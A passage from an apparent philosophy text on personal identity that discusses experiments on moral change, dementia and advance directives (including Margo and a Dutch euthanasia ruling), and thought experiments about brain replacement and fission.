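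This was a surprise because an earlier experiment had pointed to memory. Nichols and Michael Bruno had asked about a man named Jim whose brain was transplanted into another body, and people tended to say that he was still Jim only if his memories survived. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, report that other researchers have since found the moral effect in children aged eight to ten, and in adults thinking about themselves, friends or strangers. They suggest that morality seems so important because losing it affects many more people than losing one's memories does.

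Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) showed that the direction of the change also matters. Some participants read about a kind man called Phineas who became cruel after an accident like Gage's, while others read about a cruel man who became kind. The two changes were equally large, but people were more inclined to say Phineas was no longer the same person when he became cruel.

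Similarity alone does not explain why a man seems less like the same person after becoming cruel than after becoming kind, since the two changes are equally large. A common explanation is that people think everyone is good deep down, so a cruel man who becomes kind seems to be turning into his true self, while a kind man who becomes cruel seems to be losing his. If so, these judgements are mostly about what a person is really like, which is the characterization question.

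If the direction of change determined numerical identity, the real Gage's deterioration would have ended the foreman's existence, but his later improvement would have preserved the foul-mouthed man who replaced the foreman. The coach driver in Chile would then have been the same person as the man of 1849, not the foreman, even though he was probably more like the foreman. Tobia's participants rated only single changes, so they may never have noticed that their answers could lead to such an odd conclusion.

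### Different, or someone else?

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raise the main objection to these experiments, which is that they don't separate two meanings of "the same person". If Jim loses his moral conscience, it is natural to say that he is a different person, but he still owes the money he borrowed before the accident. Starmans and Bloom think that participants who deny that Jim is the same person mean only that he has become very dissimilar, so their answers don't show when people think someone ceases to exist.

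The way researchers ask the question makes this likely. In Everett and colleagues' experiments, for example, one scale ran from "completely different" to "completely identical". Someone who chooses 3 out of 7 can hardly mean that three-sevenths of the original person still exists.

Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two meanings. *Tas pats* means the same individual when contrasted with *toks pats*, which means the same in kind or character. Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika used this distinction to test whether people think memory loss ends a person's existence. When they made the distinction explicit, participants were significantly more likely to say that someone who had lost their memories was still the same person. This supports the objection, though the study tested memory rather than morals.

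Melanie Finlay and Starmans applied the distinction to moral change in *Not the Same Same* (2022), asking separately about similarity and about being the same individual. Moral change mainly affected the answers about similarity, and participants generally still treated the changed person as the same individual. So the apparent evidence that morality is essential to remaining the same individual largely disappears when questions separate the two meanings of "same".

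### Duties to a changed person

Everett and colleagues tried to answer the objection by asking about moral duties. I have duties to my mother that I don't have to a stranger, and I keep them when she changes her job or her hair because she is still my mother. If people think a mother who loses her conscience becomes a different individual, they should feel less of this special duty to her afterwards. If they think she has only become less like her old self, the duty should remain.

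In the first experiment, 290 Americans each chose someone close to them, such as a parent, spouse or friend. They then read that a mad scientist had swapped this person's brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version, both patients either thought and acted as before, lost all their memories, or lost their conscience and no longer cared about the people they had loved. Participants said which patient, if either, was the person they had chosen. They then learnt that both patients were dying and there was only enough medicine for one.

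In a second experiment, 288 participants were given the same story but were asked which patient they would take home and care for. The table gives the percentage who answered "neither" to each question.

| Answered "neither" | No mental change | Memories lost | Conscience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: is the chosen person | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| First experiment: would save | 7% | 5% | 23% |
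| Second experiment: is the chosen person | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Second experiment: would care for | 16% | 28% | 32% |

In the first experiment, people were more likely to say that neither patient was the chosen person, and to save neither, when both had lost their conscience than when there was no mental change. Everett and colleagues took this as evidence that people were thinking partly about identity. But the second experiment showed no significant difference in who people thought the patients were, and the researchers could not explain why.

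The choices about the medicine are also weak evidence about identity. Someone who thinks neither patient is her mother still has one dose and two dying strangers, and letting both die helps no one. When the patients had lost their memories, 32% said that neither was the person they had chosen, but only 5% would save neither. The much higher figure for patients without a conscience probably reflects how dangerous or unpleasant they seem. Many people would feel less obliged to a brother who became cruel, without doubting that he was their brother.

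Everett and colleagues also doubt that similarity and numerical identity can be fully separated, since Parfit's account of psychological connectedness includes lasting character traits. A person who changed in every psychological respect at once would indeed fail Parfit's test. But two strangers can be very similar without being psychologically connected, so similarity and numerical identity are still distinct, and we can still ask which of them a participant had in mind.

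### What the answers would mean for the accounts

If people are judging similarity, the experiments show what they think is most important about someone's character, but don't support one account of persistence over another. An animalist and a believer in souls can both agree that a man who loses his conscience has changed more deeply than a man who forgets his childhood. The same is true of what survivors and relatives say. A wife may have lost almost everything she loved in her husband, and this loss doesn't become less serious because he still exists.

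If people are judging numerical identity, their judgments are a problem for nearly every account. Animalism, the embodied mind account and the phenomenal account all imply that a person can survive the loss of a conscience, which contradicts the judgment that the person has ceased to exist.

They would probably disagree with the usual psychological account as well. Gage kept his memories, his language and many of his skills, which probably meets Parfit's threshold. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, suggests that the findings on moral traits call for a more detailed account of which psychological features preserve identity. If moral traits counted for more than memories, for example, a large enough moral improvement could also end someone's existence. Wagner mentions the philosopher Parker Crutchfield's argument that moral enhancement could "kill"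 the person it improves. A reformed murderer could similarly claim that the murderer no longer exists and that nobody is left to punish. Counting only changes for the worse would avoid this but bring back the strange result about the coach driver.

Moral character also develops gradually in childhood. If having one's present moral traits were necessary for existing, no adult would have been a newborn baby. Accounts that emphasise memory have a similar difficulty, since adults don't remember being born, but a chain of gradual changes can at least connect a child with an adult. A defender of the moral view could appeal to gradual change too, and say that only sudden changes end a person's existence. Whether he was still Gage would then depend on whether his character changed in an afternoon or over thirty years, even if the resulting character were the same.

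Wagner also doubts that imagined cases such as brain transplants can teach us much about real people, because our concept of a person developed in a world where such things don't happen. If he is right, stories about mad scientists are a poor way to learn what people think about actual brain injuries, whichever meaning of "same person" they have in mind. The objection is weaker against experiments that describe an accident changing someone's character, since that can happen.

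Four-dimensionalists can accept either reading. They can say that one person has a kind temporal part followed by a cruel one. Or they can count stages as parts of the same person only if their moral characters are similar, so that one person ends where another begins. A believer in souls could likewise say that the soul stays when the character changes, or that it leaves.

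## Dementia, and whether the patient is the person who fell ill

K.C. lost his episodic memories in a single accident and lived for another three decades with much of his mind intact. Dementia usually progresses over years, and by the end a person can lose their skills, beliefs, attachments and character as well as their memories. Dementia is therefore a harder test than amnesia for the psychological account. Whether the patient is still the same person also matters in practice, because people leave instructions about how doctors should treat them if they develop dementia.

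### What the two diseases take

Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60–70% of dementia cases and typically lasts 8 to 12 years from the first symptoms to death, according to *Clinical Trajectories of Neurodegenerative Diseases in Older Adults* (2026). The disease damages the hippocampus and nearby areas early on, so the first symptom is usually trouble forming new episodic memories. Patients repeat questions and forget recent conversations, but still remember their youth fairly well. The review *Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports that planning and problem-solving then get worse and patients may struggle to find words, while general knowledge declines more slowly. Apathy is common and often appears before patients lose much of their independence, but delusions and hallucinations tend to come late. Eventually patients depend on others for everything.

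Frontotemporal dementia mainly attacks the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. Its most common form, the behavioural variant, changes behaviour before it has much effect on memory, at least in the textbook description. In *Fourteen years later*, Piguet, Clarke and colleagues (2025) studied 110 patients at a Sydney clinic whose symptoms had begun at an average age of 58. At the first visit, 89% were apathetic, 83% had lost sympathy or empathy, and 81% had become disinhibited. Doctors refer up to 44% of patients to a psychiatrist first, because the early signs look like mental illness or bad behaviour.

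The two diseases overlap more than this suggests. The official criteria for the behavioural variant include a pattern in which planning is impaired while episodic memory and spatial ability are relatively spared, but only 14.5% of the Sydney patients showed it. Some patients have severe memory loss from the start. Of the 27 brains examined after death, eight had the pathology of Alzheimer's disease. A diagnosis is therefore only a rough guide to what a particular patient has lost.

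Dementia is like removing a ship's planks without replacing them, with different planks going first in Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia. Plutarch's ship is complete at every stage, and the puzzle is whether it is still the original. If planks are only removed, the puzzle becomes when the ship stops existing. Even a bare hull is what remains of the old ship rather than a new one, so anyone who thinks that dementia turns a patient into a *different* person has to explain where the new person came from.

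### What relatives report

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives which losses made a patient seem like someone else. The survey was completed by 248 people recruited through online support groups. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, and 58, who served as a comparison group, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys muscle control. About three-quarters of the participants were the patient's spouse or partner, and 79% dealt with the patient every day.

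The relatives rated the severity of symptoms such as memory loss, language problems and depression. They also rated how much the patient had changed on 30 traits. Half of these, such as honesty and compassion, were closely connected with morality, and the other half, such as curiosity and humour, were not. The relatives then answered four questions about identity and one about how much the illness impaired daily life. The table gives the average answers.

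| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1–5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0–100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How much does the illness impair daily life? (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

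Frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity most and ALS least. Severity does not explain the difference, because all three diseases impaired daily life about equally.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change was associated with a loss of perceived identity when the others stayed the same. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a very strong one, moral change scored 0.73 and language problems 0.15. Memory loss scored −0.03, effectively zero, and neither depression nor the non-moral traits had a detectable effect. The Wall Street Journal illustrated the finding with Edith, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who had forgotten even her children's names but kept her warmth and sweetness. Her children felt she was still Edith.

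Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change scored a little over 0.5 and memory loss 0.28. The memory result was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. However, *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* lends some support to the null result, reporting no correlation between a patient's memory problems and the carer's sense that the relationship had continued.

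Asking relatives has other drawbacks. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife hurt by her husband's coldness might rate him lower on both. Relatives also had to compare the patient with the person they had known before symptoms appeared, on average eight years earlier. Those who join support groups may be having a harder time than most. As with the experiments on imagined accidents, ratings of "the same person underneath" probably measure similarity rather than numerical identity.

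Tests of the patients themselves give some support to relatives' reports of moral change. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with behavioural frontotemporal dementia. These patients generally still knew the moral rules, but in several studies they were more willing than healthy people to harm one person directly to save others, and less troubled by it. They also judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently, and accidental harm more harshly. People with Alzheimer's disease mostly kept their aversion to hurting others, although in one study they reasoned less well about moral problems than healthy people.

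These studies were small, and none had more than 37 patients with any one disease. A patient's answer to a trolley problem is also weak evidence of how he treats his wife. Being willing to sacrifice one person to save five is not obviously wrong, and in one study of seven patients with frontotemporal dementia, it seemed to come from kindness rather than indifference.

### The argument that the patient is someone else

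Some caregivers interviewed for the studies in *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia* (2026) said that dementia might turn someone into a different person altogether. There is a philosophical argument that this is literally true.

1. A person who exists now is the same person as someone in the future only if the two are psychologically continuous.
2. Severe dementia breaks psychological continuity.
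3. Therefore a patient with severe dementia is not the person who fell ill.

On this view, the person who fell ill no longer exists, even though her body is alive and her family visits it. *Descendants and Advance Directives* credits the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser with being the first to use this argument to question instructions that people write before they develop dementia.

The claim that dementia breaks continuity is doubtful because the decline is usually gradual, and psychological continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connections from one day to the next. Suppose a woman loses one in a thousand of her remaining psychological links every day. After ten years, only about 2.6% of the links she had at diagnosis remain (0.999^3,650 ≈ 0.026), so hardly anything connects her directly to the woman she was then. But she kept 99.9% of her links from each day to the next, so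 the chain never broke if continuity depends on the *proportion* of links that lasts overnight.

Parfit's own threshold, however, is a *number* of links, and a patient with few beliefs, memories and intentions left may not have that many in total. If she doesn't, she is never strongly connected with herself the day before, and her continuity fails every night. The argument then implies either that there is a new person every morning or that no lasting person is there at all. Its defenders want to show instead that there is one new person, who lives with dementia for years and has interests of her own.

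Boniolo (2021), in *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity*, objects that Dresser never says when the break in psychological continuity happens. Boniolo also points to the lucid episodes that some people have even in severe dementia. If the earlier person had ceased to exist, she would seem to return during each episode and then cease to exist again. It is more plausible that some of her memories and attachments were still in her brain all along but she could not reach them. If so, her psychological continuity had not been broken, even if it seemed so to her family.

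A defender could drop continuity and require plenty of direct links between the start and end of the illness. But direct links are not transitive, so this brings back the problem of Reid's general. It might also mean that healthy people are replaced several times in a long life. Lyreskog (2021), in *Withering Minds*, imagines a doctor telling a patient's daughter that the mother of her childhood is long gone, "Several times over, probably", and that this doesn't matter. The daughter would have good reason to think the doctor had missed what was wrong with her mother.

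The argument is stronger for a massive stroke, which can destroy many links at once, or for the very last stage of dementia, when almost nothing of the patient's psychology remains. But at that stage the comparison with the ship suggests only that a person has ended, not that another has begun.

### Living to suffer dementia

If survival requires psychological continuity and severe dementia destroys it, then nobody can live to suffer severe dementia. A woman newly diagnosed with dementia could fear ceasing to exist, but the confusion and distress of the final years would happen to someone else.

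Porteri (2018) replies in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences* that patients don't see it this way. They worry about their own future with the disease, and the changes terrify them because they expect to undergo them. One could answer that they are confused about what they fear. But suppose the woman learns that staff in the local nursing home handle people with severe dementia roughly and ignore their pain. She would probably want to go somewhere else for her own sake, not out of sympathy for a future stranger. Her fear is the same one people feel when they hear about Williams's captor.

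This is not proof, since a good enough argument could show that the fear is a mistake. But the usual reasons for believing that survival requires psychological continuity come from cases in which someone's psychology moves to another body, as in a brain transplant. It is natural to say that the person goes with it. In dementia, nothing moves to another body. Even if we would go with our memories and character to a new body, it doesn't follow that we cease to exist when they fade.

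Porteri also reports some odd consequences that the bioethicist Robert Olick drew from the argument. A patient with severe dementia would be "newly dead", her husband might be a widower, and life insurers would have to decide whether to pay. These show how far the argument is from ordinary practice, but they don't refute it, because a theory can be true even if its legal consequences are inconvenient.

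Relatives' grief is also weak evidence about whether the patient is still the same person. Lyreskog quotes the philosopher Harry Lesser, who thought that relatives can't literally believe the patient has gone, because they would then be less distressed. Lyreskog answers that carers' grief is more common in the months and years before the patient's death than in the months after it. But a man can grieve for the conversations he used to have with his wife while believing that the patient is still her.

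### McMahan's embodied mind account

McMahan agrees that the patient is still there, but thinks that her earlier self has less reason to care about her. In *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (1995), he argues that a person and a human organism are different things, so each needs its own account of death. The organism dies when it stops functioning as an integrated whole, but the person ceases to exist when the capacity for consciousness is permanently lost, which can happen much earlier.

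McMahan developed the view in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), which distinguishes three ways in which a brain can continue. Physical continuity means the brain keeps its matter or replaces it gradually. Functional continuity means it keeps its basic psychological capacities, above all the capacity for consciousness. Organisational continuity means it keeps the detailed structure on which particular memories, beliefs and character traits depend. He holds that a person survives as long as the brain has enough physical and functional continuity. Alzheimer's disease ruins the brain's organisation long before it ends consciousness, so on this view the patient continues to exist until consciousness is permanently lost.

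McMahan separates this from what he calls egoistic concern, the special concern people have for their own future. He thinks the rational basis for this concern depends on all three kinds of continuity and weakens as they do. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease will still exist in the last stage, but as "merely a fragment" of her former self, and it is rational for her to care less about what happens to her then.

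Lyreskog finds it odd that someone could have weaker reasons for egoistic concern about a future person who is still herself. But a woman might reasonably care less about whether she will hear good music in ten years if she will be unable to follow it. It is much harder to believe that she should care less about being in agony, because pain requires hardly any of the mental organisation that dementia destroys, and it will hurt her whether or not she remembers who she is. McMahan's discount is therefore plausible for the interests that shaped her earlier life, but much less so for suffering.

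Lyreskog's other objection is the story of Fenix, a 65-year-old man left barely conscious by late-stage Alzheimer's disease. His family feel that he has gone. An experimental treatment then regrows his brain tissue over three years. At 68 he has normal mental abilities for his age, but none of his old memories, values or attachments. In terms of the ship, most of the old planks had gone before the carpenters fitted new ones, and the new ones follow a different design. Fenix's brain supported consciousness throughout, so on McMahan's account he has survived. Lyreskog thinks that he has not, and that Fenix's earlier self might well dread a stranger taking over his body and sitting down with his family.

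Lyreskog therefore proposes a revised embodied mind account. To survive, a person must also keep the personality, values and relationships that matter most to them, though not necessarily their memories. Lyreskog concludes that the healthy man of 68 is definitely not Fenix, and that it is "more correct" to say that the barely conscious patient is not Fenix than that he is. On this account, identity can have borderline cases.

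The revision fits what many relatives say, but, like the view that moral traits are essential, it may imply that a reformed murderer is no longer the murderer. It also brings back the conclusion that nobody who develops dementia survives as the same person to suffer its last stage. If doctors had warned Fenix that the treatment would be painful, he would have had as much reason as H.M. to dread the pain as his own. His horror at losing everything he values is understandable even if he will survive the loss.

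Because McMahan distinguishes the person from the organism, his account also faces the too-many-thinkers objection. A defender can reply that the organism thinks only because it has a part that thinks, just as a car hoots only because it has a horn. This reply is reasonable, though it implies that each of us is only a part of the organism.

### The organism and the stream of experience

Animalists such as Eric Olson can say that the patient has survived because she is the same organism as the person who fell ill. David DeGrazia used a similar idea to answer what he called the "someone else problem". The problem arises only if we are essentially persons, so that whoever stops being a person stops existing. If we are essentially human animals, a woman can stop being a person and still exist, just as she can stop being a student.

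Animalism avoids the too-many-thinkers objection, but it also implies that a patient in a permanent vegetative state still exists. A woman who learns that she will exist in ten years therefore learns very little about how much to fear those years.

Boniolo's alternative also allows the patient to survive. It identifies a person with the "whole phenotype", the continuous development of all the body's systems together. Nobody thinks that heart disease turns a patient into someone else, and Boniolo sees no reason to treat brain disease differently. But this comparison assumes that the psychological account is wrong. Defenders of that account treat brain disease differently because the brain, unlike the heart, supports memory and character.

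On the phenomenal account, someone with severe dementia survives as long as she can still have experiences, even if she can't remember them. This explains particularly well why a newly diagnosed woman might dread the pain of the last stage. But on this account, the losses that distress families most have no bearing on whether the patient survives, because she can still have experiences after losing everything that gave them meaning.

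Until the patient permanently loses consciousness, animalism and the embodied mind and phenomenal accounts nearly always agree that the patient is the person who fell ill. Dementia therefore gives little reason to choose between them. It is a more serious problem for psychological accounts that set a high threshold for survival, and for those that treat moral character as essential.

### Margo's instructions

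An advance directive is a set of instructions for when someone can no longer make her own medical decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal view is that doctors should follow it out of respect for her autonomy. But if the patient is not the person who wrote the directive, this reason no longer applies, since I can't refuse antibiotics on behalf of a stranger. Wagner points out that asking relatives what the patient would have wanted would also be useless, because the patient would not be the person they remember.

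The philosopher Allen Buchanan called this the "slavery argument", because one person would be controlling what happens to another. He answered it in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988) by arguing that dementia severe enough to raise the problem also destroys some of the preconditions for being a person, so there is no new person whose rights could conflict with the directive. This fits the comparison with the ship, but it doesn't mean the directive should always be followed. A being that isn't a person can still enjoy things and feel pain, as a dog can, and its interests might count against letting it die.

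The best-known case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik visited. Firlik described her as severely incapacitated but "one of the happiest people I have known" (recounted in Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure her.

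Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive. He did not think there were two Margos. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* (Rutenkröger, 2025) summarises his distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in things we do because we enjoy them, like playing softball or watching a favourite film again. Critical interests are in what makes a life go well as a whole, such as raising children, having close friends or dying with dignity. Dworkin held that critical interests matter more, and that Margo still has hers even though she no longer thinks about them. Letting her die would therefore serve her own interests as well as respect her autonomy.

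Dresser's first reply is that Margo with dementia is a different person, so the directive doesn't apply to her. The second is that a happy woman "will experience clear harm" if doctors let her die for the sake of interests she no longer cares about. Dresser also doubts that most people plan their lives around critical interests, since they tend to adapt as their circumstances change. Only the first reply depends on identity, so the second is unaffected if the first fails, as the problems with continuity suggest it does.

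Dworkin thought that a patient's present wishes lose their authority when she can no longer act on her own convictions. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska objects that someone may still have convictions when she is too confused to act on them. A woman who once prized her independence might now care most about her family. She might need help to work out what this implies for her treatment, but Jaworska thinks her present values should guide the decision. If Margo still enjoys herself but no longer has any convictions, Jaworska's argument doesn't apply to her, though Dresser's point about harm still does.

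Porteri sides with Dworkin, arguing that writing a directive itself proves that the patient wanted her life to stay consistent with her values. Writing one is good evidence of what she wanted at the time, but Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether the directive should still bind her when she no longer wants that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another objection, that a decision about treatment can affect only the patient's present and future, so it is hard to see why her past interests should count. Dworkin could reply that, just as the last chapter can spoil a novel, how a life ends affects how good it was as a whole.

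Rutenkröger reaches Dworkin's conclusion while accepting that dementia may create a new person. Pneumonia often causes delirium, a sudden state of confusion, in people with dementia. If Alzheimer's disease turned the original Margo into Margo 2, Rutenkröger argues, delirium could turn her into a miserable Margo 3. In that case, treating the pneumonia might not save a happy life. Since the outcome is uncertain, Rutenkröger would follow the directive, partly because the original Margo had the body first and so has something like a property right over it.

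The warning about delirium is useful because philosophers tend to assume that Margo will be happy again after antibiotics. But delirium can be temporary, and if Margo 2 returns a week later, it is much easier to believe that she was there all along than that she came back into existence. A property right is also a strange answer to the slavery argument, which objects to one person owning the body that another person lives in.

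Jaworska can treat Margo as one person and still let her present values override the directive, while Rutenkröger counts several people and still follows the directive. They disagree about how much weight a patient's earlier values should have once she no longer holds them.

### The Dutch case

The same disagreement reached the courts in the Netherlands, where euthanasia is legal under certain conditions. A woman with Alzheimer's disease had signed a request for euthanasia in 2012, saying she did not want to live in a home for people with dementia. She later revised it to say that she wanted to die when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she was 74 and in a nursing home. She often said she wanted to die, but at other times said it was too soon. Her doctor judged that she was suffering unbearably and could no longer decide about euthanasia. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee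 without telling her. When the woman moved to get up during the procedure, her family held her and the doctor continued.

A review committee found that the doctor had not acted with due care, and prosecutors brought a case against her. A court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court let the acquittal stand, and ruled that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia even if advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will. The other legal conditions still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. A doctor may use the circumstances to interpret an unclear request, but must not carry it out if the patient's words or behaviour show that the request doesn't fit her present situation.

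If the different-person argument were right, the woman who died would not be the one who signed the request, so no wording in it could have justified ending her life. Only her own remarks in the nursing home could have counted as asking to die, and those were mixed. On animalism and on the embodied mind and phenomenal accounts, the woman in the nursing home had made the request herself, but she also said that it was too soon. She could have changed her mind, or she could have no longer understood what she was deciding. Knowing that she was the same woman doesn't help much in telling which, since either can happen to someone who remains the same person.

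The ruling doesn't go as far as Dworkin did. He would have let Margo die of pneumonia even though she was happy, whereas Dutch law requires unbearable suffering before a doctor can end a patient's life. Refusing antibiotics is also different from asking for a lethal injection, so a country could consistently follow Margo's directive and still forbid a doctor to kill her.

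## Reassembled bodies, divided persons and borderline cases

Each real case so far has had only one candidate for being the original person. A family might doubt that the patient in the nursing home is the woman who fell ill, but nobody else could be her. Hobbes's puzzle is harder because it ends with two ships. Ordinary life has no counterpart to his second ship, since the matter a body sheds disperses into air, water and other living things, and nobody collects it. Philosophers have therefore invented cases in which one person has two possible successors. They have also invented cases with one successor who is neither clearly the same person nor clearly someone else.

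### The traveller and the demons

One of the oldest such stories is in the *Da zhidu lun*, a Buddhist treatise probably composed around the start of the fourth century. The Sanskrit original is lost, but a Chinese translation from about a century later survives. Huang and Ganeri translate the story into English in *Is This Me?*.

An envoy spends the night alone in an empty house. A demon carries in a corpse, and a second demon arrives and claims it. They ask the envoy which of them brought it. He expects to die whatever he says, so he tells the truth and names the first demon. The second demon angrily tears off his arm, and the first replaces it with an arm from the corpse. They carry on until they have replaced his whole body, including his head, with the corpse's. Then they eat the old body, wipe their mouths and leave.

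The man can't tell whether he still has a body, since the one he has is entirely someone else's. In the morning he returns, half mad, and asks some monks. They tell him that his body "has always had no I, not just now", and that people think of a body as theirs only because certain elements have combined in it. He accepts this and reaches awakening.

The treatise uses the story more narrowly, to answer an opponent who argues that there must be a self because each of us finds an "I" in our own body and not in other people's. The traveller is a counterexample, since he comes to think of another man's body as himself. Huang and Ganeri take the point to be that nothing makes it correct to apply the concept "I" to one body rather than another. They think the monks' conclusion that there is no self goes further than the story justifies. The traveller remembers the body his mother gave birth to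 and finds his way home, so Buddhists of a rival school, who based identity on psychological continuity, could say that he had survived in a new body.

If memories depend on the brain, a man with the corpse's head should not remember the traveller's mother. The story doesn't discuss this. On the embodied mind account, the traveller presumably died when his head was removed.

The demons eat the old body, which could have been the second ship. If they had put the torn-off parts back together, two men would have had a claim to be the traveller. The Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem wrote a dialogue that does include rival claimants. Hylas believes that a machine could bring him back from the dead by copying the structure of his body. Philonous offers to kill him and then make an unlimited number of copies, and asks which of them would be Hylas. Hylas concedes that each copy would have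 its own self, similar to his but not the same, and then has no answer.

### The matter a brain sheds

A version closer to Hobbes's puzzle starts from ordinary metabolism. Suppose that over several years new matter gradually replaces the old matter in the part of your brain that produces consciousness, and that aliens secretly collect the old matter. They then reassemble it in its original arrangement, inside an otherwise new brain and body, and someone wakes up. Call her Rebuilt, and call the person who has been living your life in the meantime Continuer.

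Some accounts imply that Rebuilt and Continuer are both you. Someone who thinks you survive the tank of acid might say that you exist whenever the same matter is producing consciousness, which would make you Rebuilt. But that rule needed an exception for slow replacement, and the exception makes you Continuer. Rebuilt and Continuer are two people, so the rule and its exception conflict, as the first two claims about the ship do.

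Most accounts avoid this result. For an animalist, you are Continuer, because she is the organism that stayed alive, and Rebuilt is a new organism made partly from old material. The embodied mind account and Duncan's version of the phenomenal account agree, because the shed matter had no capacity for consciousness while the aliens were storing it. A psychological account could go either way if the aliens also copied your memories into the rest of Rebuilt's brain. Rebuilt would count as you if any cause of psychological continuity is enough, but not if the cause has to be the normal one.

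The human case is therefore easier than the ship case. The same life continues in Continuer but not in Rebuilt, which gives us a reason to choose between them that we lack for Hobbes's ships, since neither ship has a life.

### Replacing a brain in ten seconds

Gradual replacement seems harmless when it takes years, but less clearly so when it takes seconds. In each of three imaginary operations, aliens replace every neuron in the part of your brain that produces consciousness with a perfect copy and destroy the originals.

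- You are under anaesthetic, and the aliens replace the neurons one at a time, finishing in ten seconds.
- You are under anaesthetic, and the aliens remove all the neurons together, then put in a complete set of copies ten seconds later.
- You are awake with your eyes closed, enjoying a piece of chocolate. The aliens replace the neurons one at a time over ten seconds, and the taste continues without any change.

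Dainton and Duncan set no limit on the speed of gradual replacement, so on their accounts you survive the one-at-a-time operations but not the sudden one. On McMahan's account, you survive complete replacement only if it is much slower, so you don't survive any of these operations.

Both answers are hard to accept. When you are unconscious, replacing the neurons one at a time seems hardly better than replacing them together, since the only advantage is that the new neurons are briefly connected to old ones while nobody is experiencing anything. But when you are awake, it is hard to believe that you are gone before you finish tasting the chocolate. The anaesthetic should make no difference, as with the operation on the politician's brain, so at least one of these reactions is probably wrong, but it is hard to say which.

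In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit describes a similar pair of operations. He imagines that all his brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him. Surgeons could replace them with healthy replicas in a hundred operations, a hundredth of the brain at a time. His brain would then continue to exist, like a ship that gets a few new planks whenever it comes into port. Or they could remove all the old parts before inserting the new ones, which would give him a new brain. If a person survives only as long as the same brain does, Parfit would survive the first procedure but not the second, even though both put the same new cells in the same head and differ only in the order of the steps.

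### One person into two

In these operations the original neurons are gone, so there is only one candidate at the end. Philosophers imagine dividing a brain to get two candidates with equally good claims.

Thought experiments about dividing a person are partly based on real surgery. Surgeons sometimes remove one of the brain's two hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy, and patients can survive this. Suppose that each half of your brain could support your whole mental life, and that surgeons could transplant either half into another body. If they destroyed one half and transplanted the other, the person who woke up would have your memories and half of your brain. If you could survive losing half your brain and could also survive a brain transplant, it seems you could survive both together.

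Now suppose the surgeons transplant both halves, each into a different body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two people who wake up Lefty and Righty. Both remember your life and intend to carry out your plans.

1. Lefty is psychologically continuous with you, so you = Lefty.
2. Righty is psychologically continuous with you, so you = Righty.
3. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so Lefty = Righty.
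4. Lefty and Righty are two people, so Lefty ≠ Righty.

With the ships, someone can escape the contradiction by deciding that form matters more than original timber, or the reverse. That doesn't work for Lefty and Righty, because both have the same kind of claim to be the original person.

Theodore Sider's *All the World's a Stage* points out that a formally similar problem arises for any relation that can branch, including bodily continuity. The embodied mind account is vulnerable because both recipients have a working half of your brain, and so is the phenomenal account if a stream of experience can fork. Most animalists avoid the contradiction because they hold that an organism doesn't move with its transplanted brain, so you are left behind with an empty head and neither recipient is you. Many people find that hard to believe, and their answer wouldn't help if a whole human being split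 in two like an amoeba.

The most common solution adds a no-branching clause, which says that a future person is you only if she is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else alive at that time is. Neither Lefty nor Righty then counts as you, so you cease to exist and two new people begin. The clause isn't circular, because we can tell that Lefty and Righty are two people without first knowing whether either of them is you.

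The main objection is that this makes your survival depend on things that should be irrelevant to it. You live if a surgeon drops one half of your brain on the floor and transplants the other, but you die if both transplants succeed, or if the surgeons transplant one half and leave the other in place. If copying is enough for psychological continuity, a machine could kill you by copying your mental states into another brain, without physically harming you.

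Many facts about people depend on others in this way. A woman can stop being the tallest person in her office because someone taller joins, but she doesn't stop existing, and it is mysterious how Righty's waking up in the next room could make you stop existing. The clause prevents the contradiction but doesn't explain why a second success should end your existence.

Parfit included such a clause in his own criterion, but did not think it settled a real question about what would happen to him. In a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, Parfit (1993) says that identity is indeterminate in cases like this, so the question has no answer.

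### Two people all along

David Lewis's solution is that two people were there before the operation. He thought a person is made up of person-stages, which are short-lived temporal parts. A stage is a physical object that can walk, talk and think, but it can't do anything that takes longer than it lasts. A person is a collection of stages all linked to one another by mental continuity and connectedness, and it includes every stage that is linked in this way to all the others.

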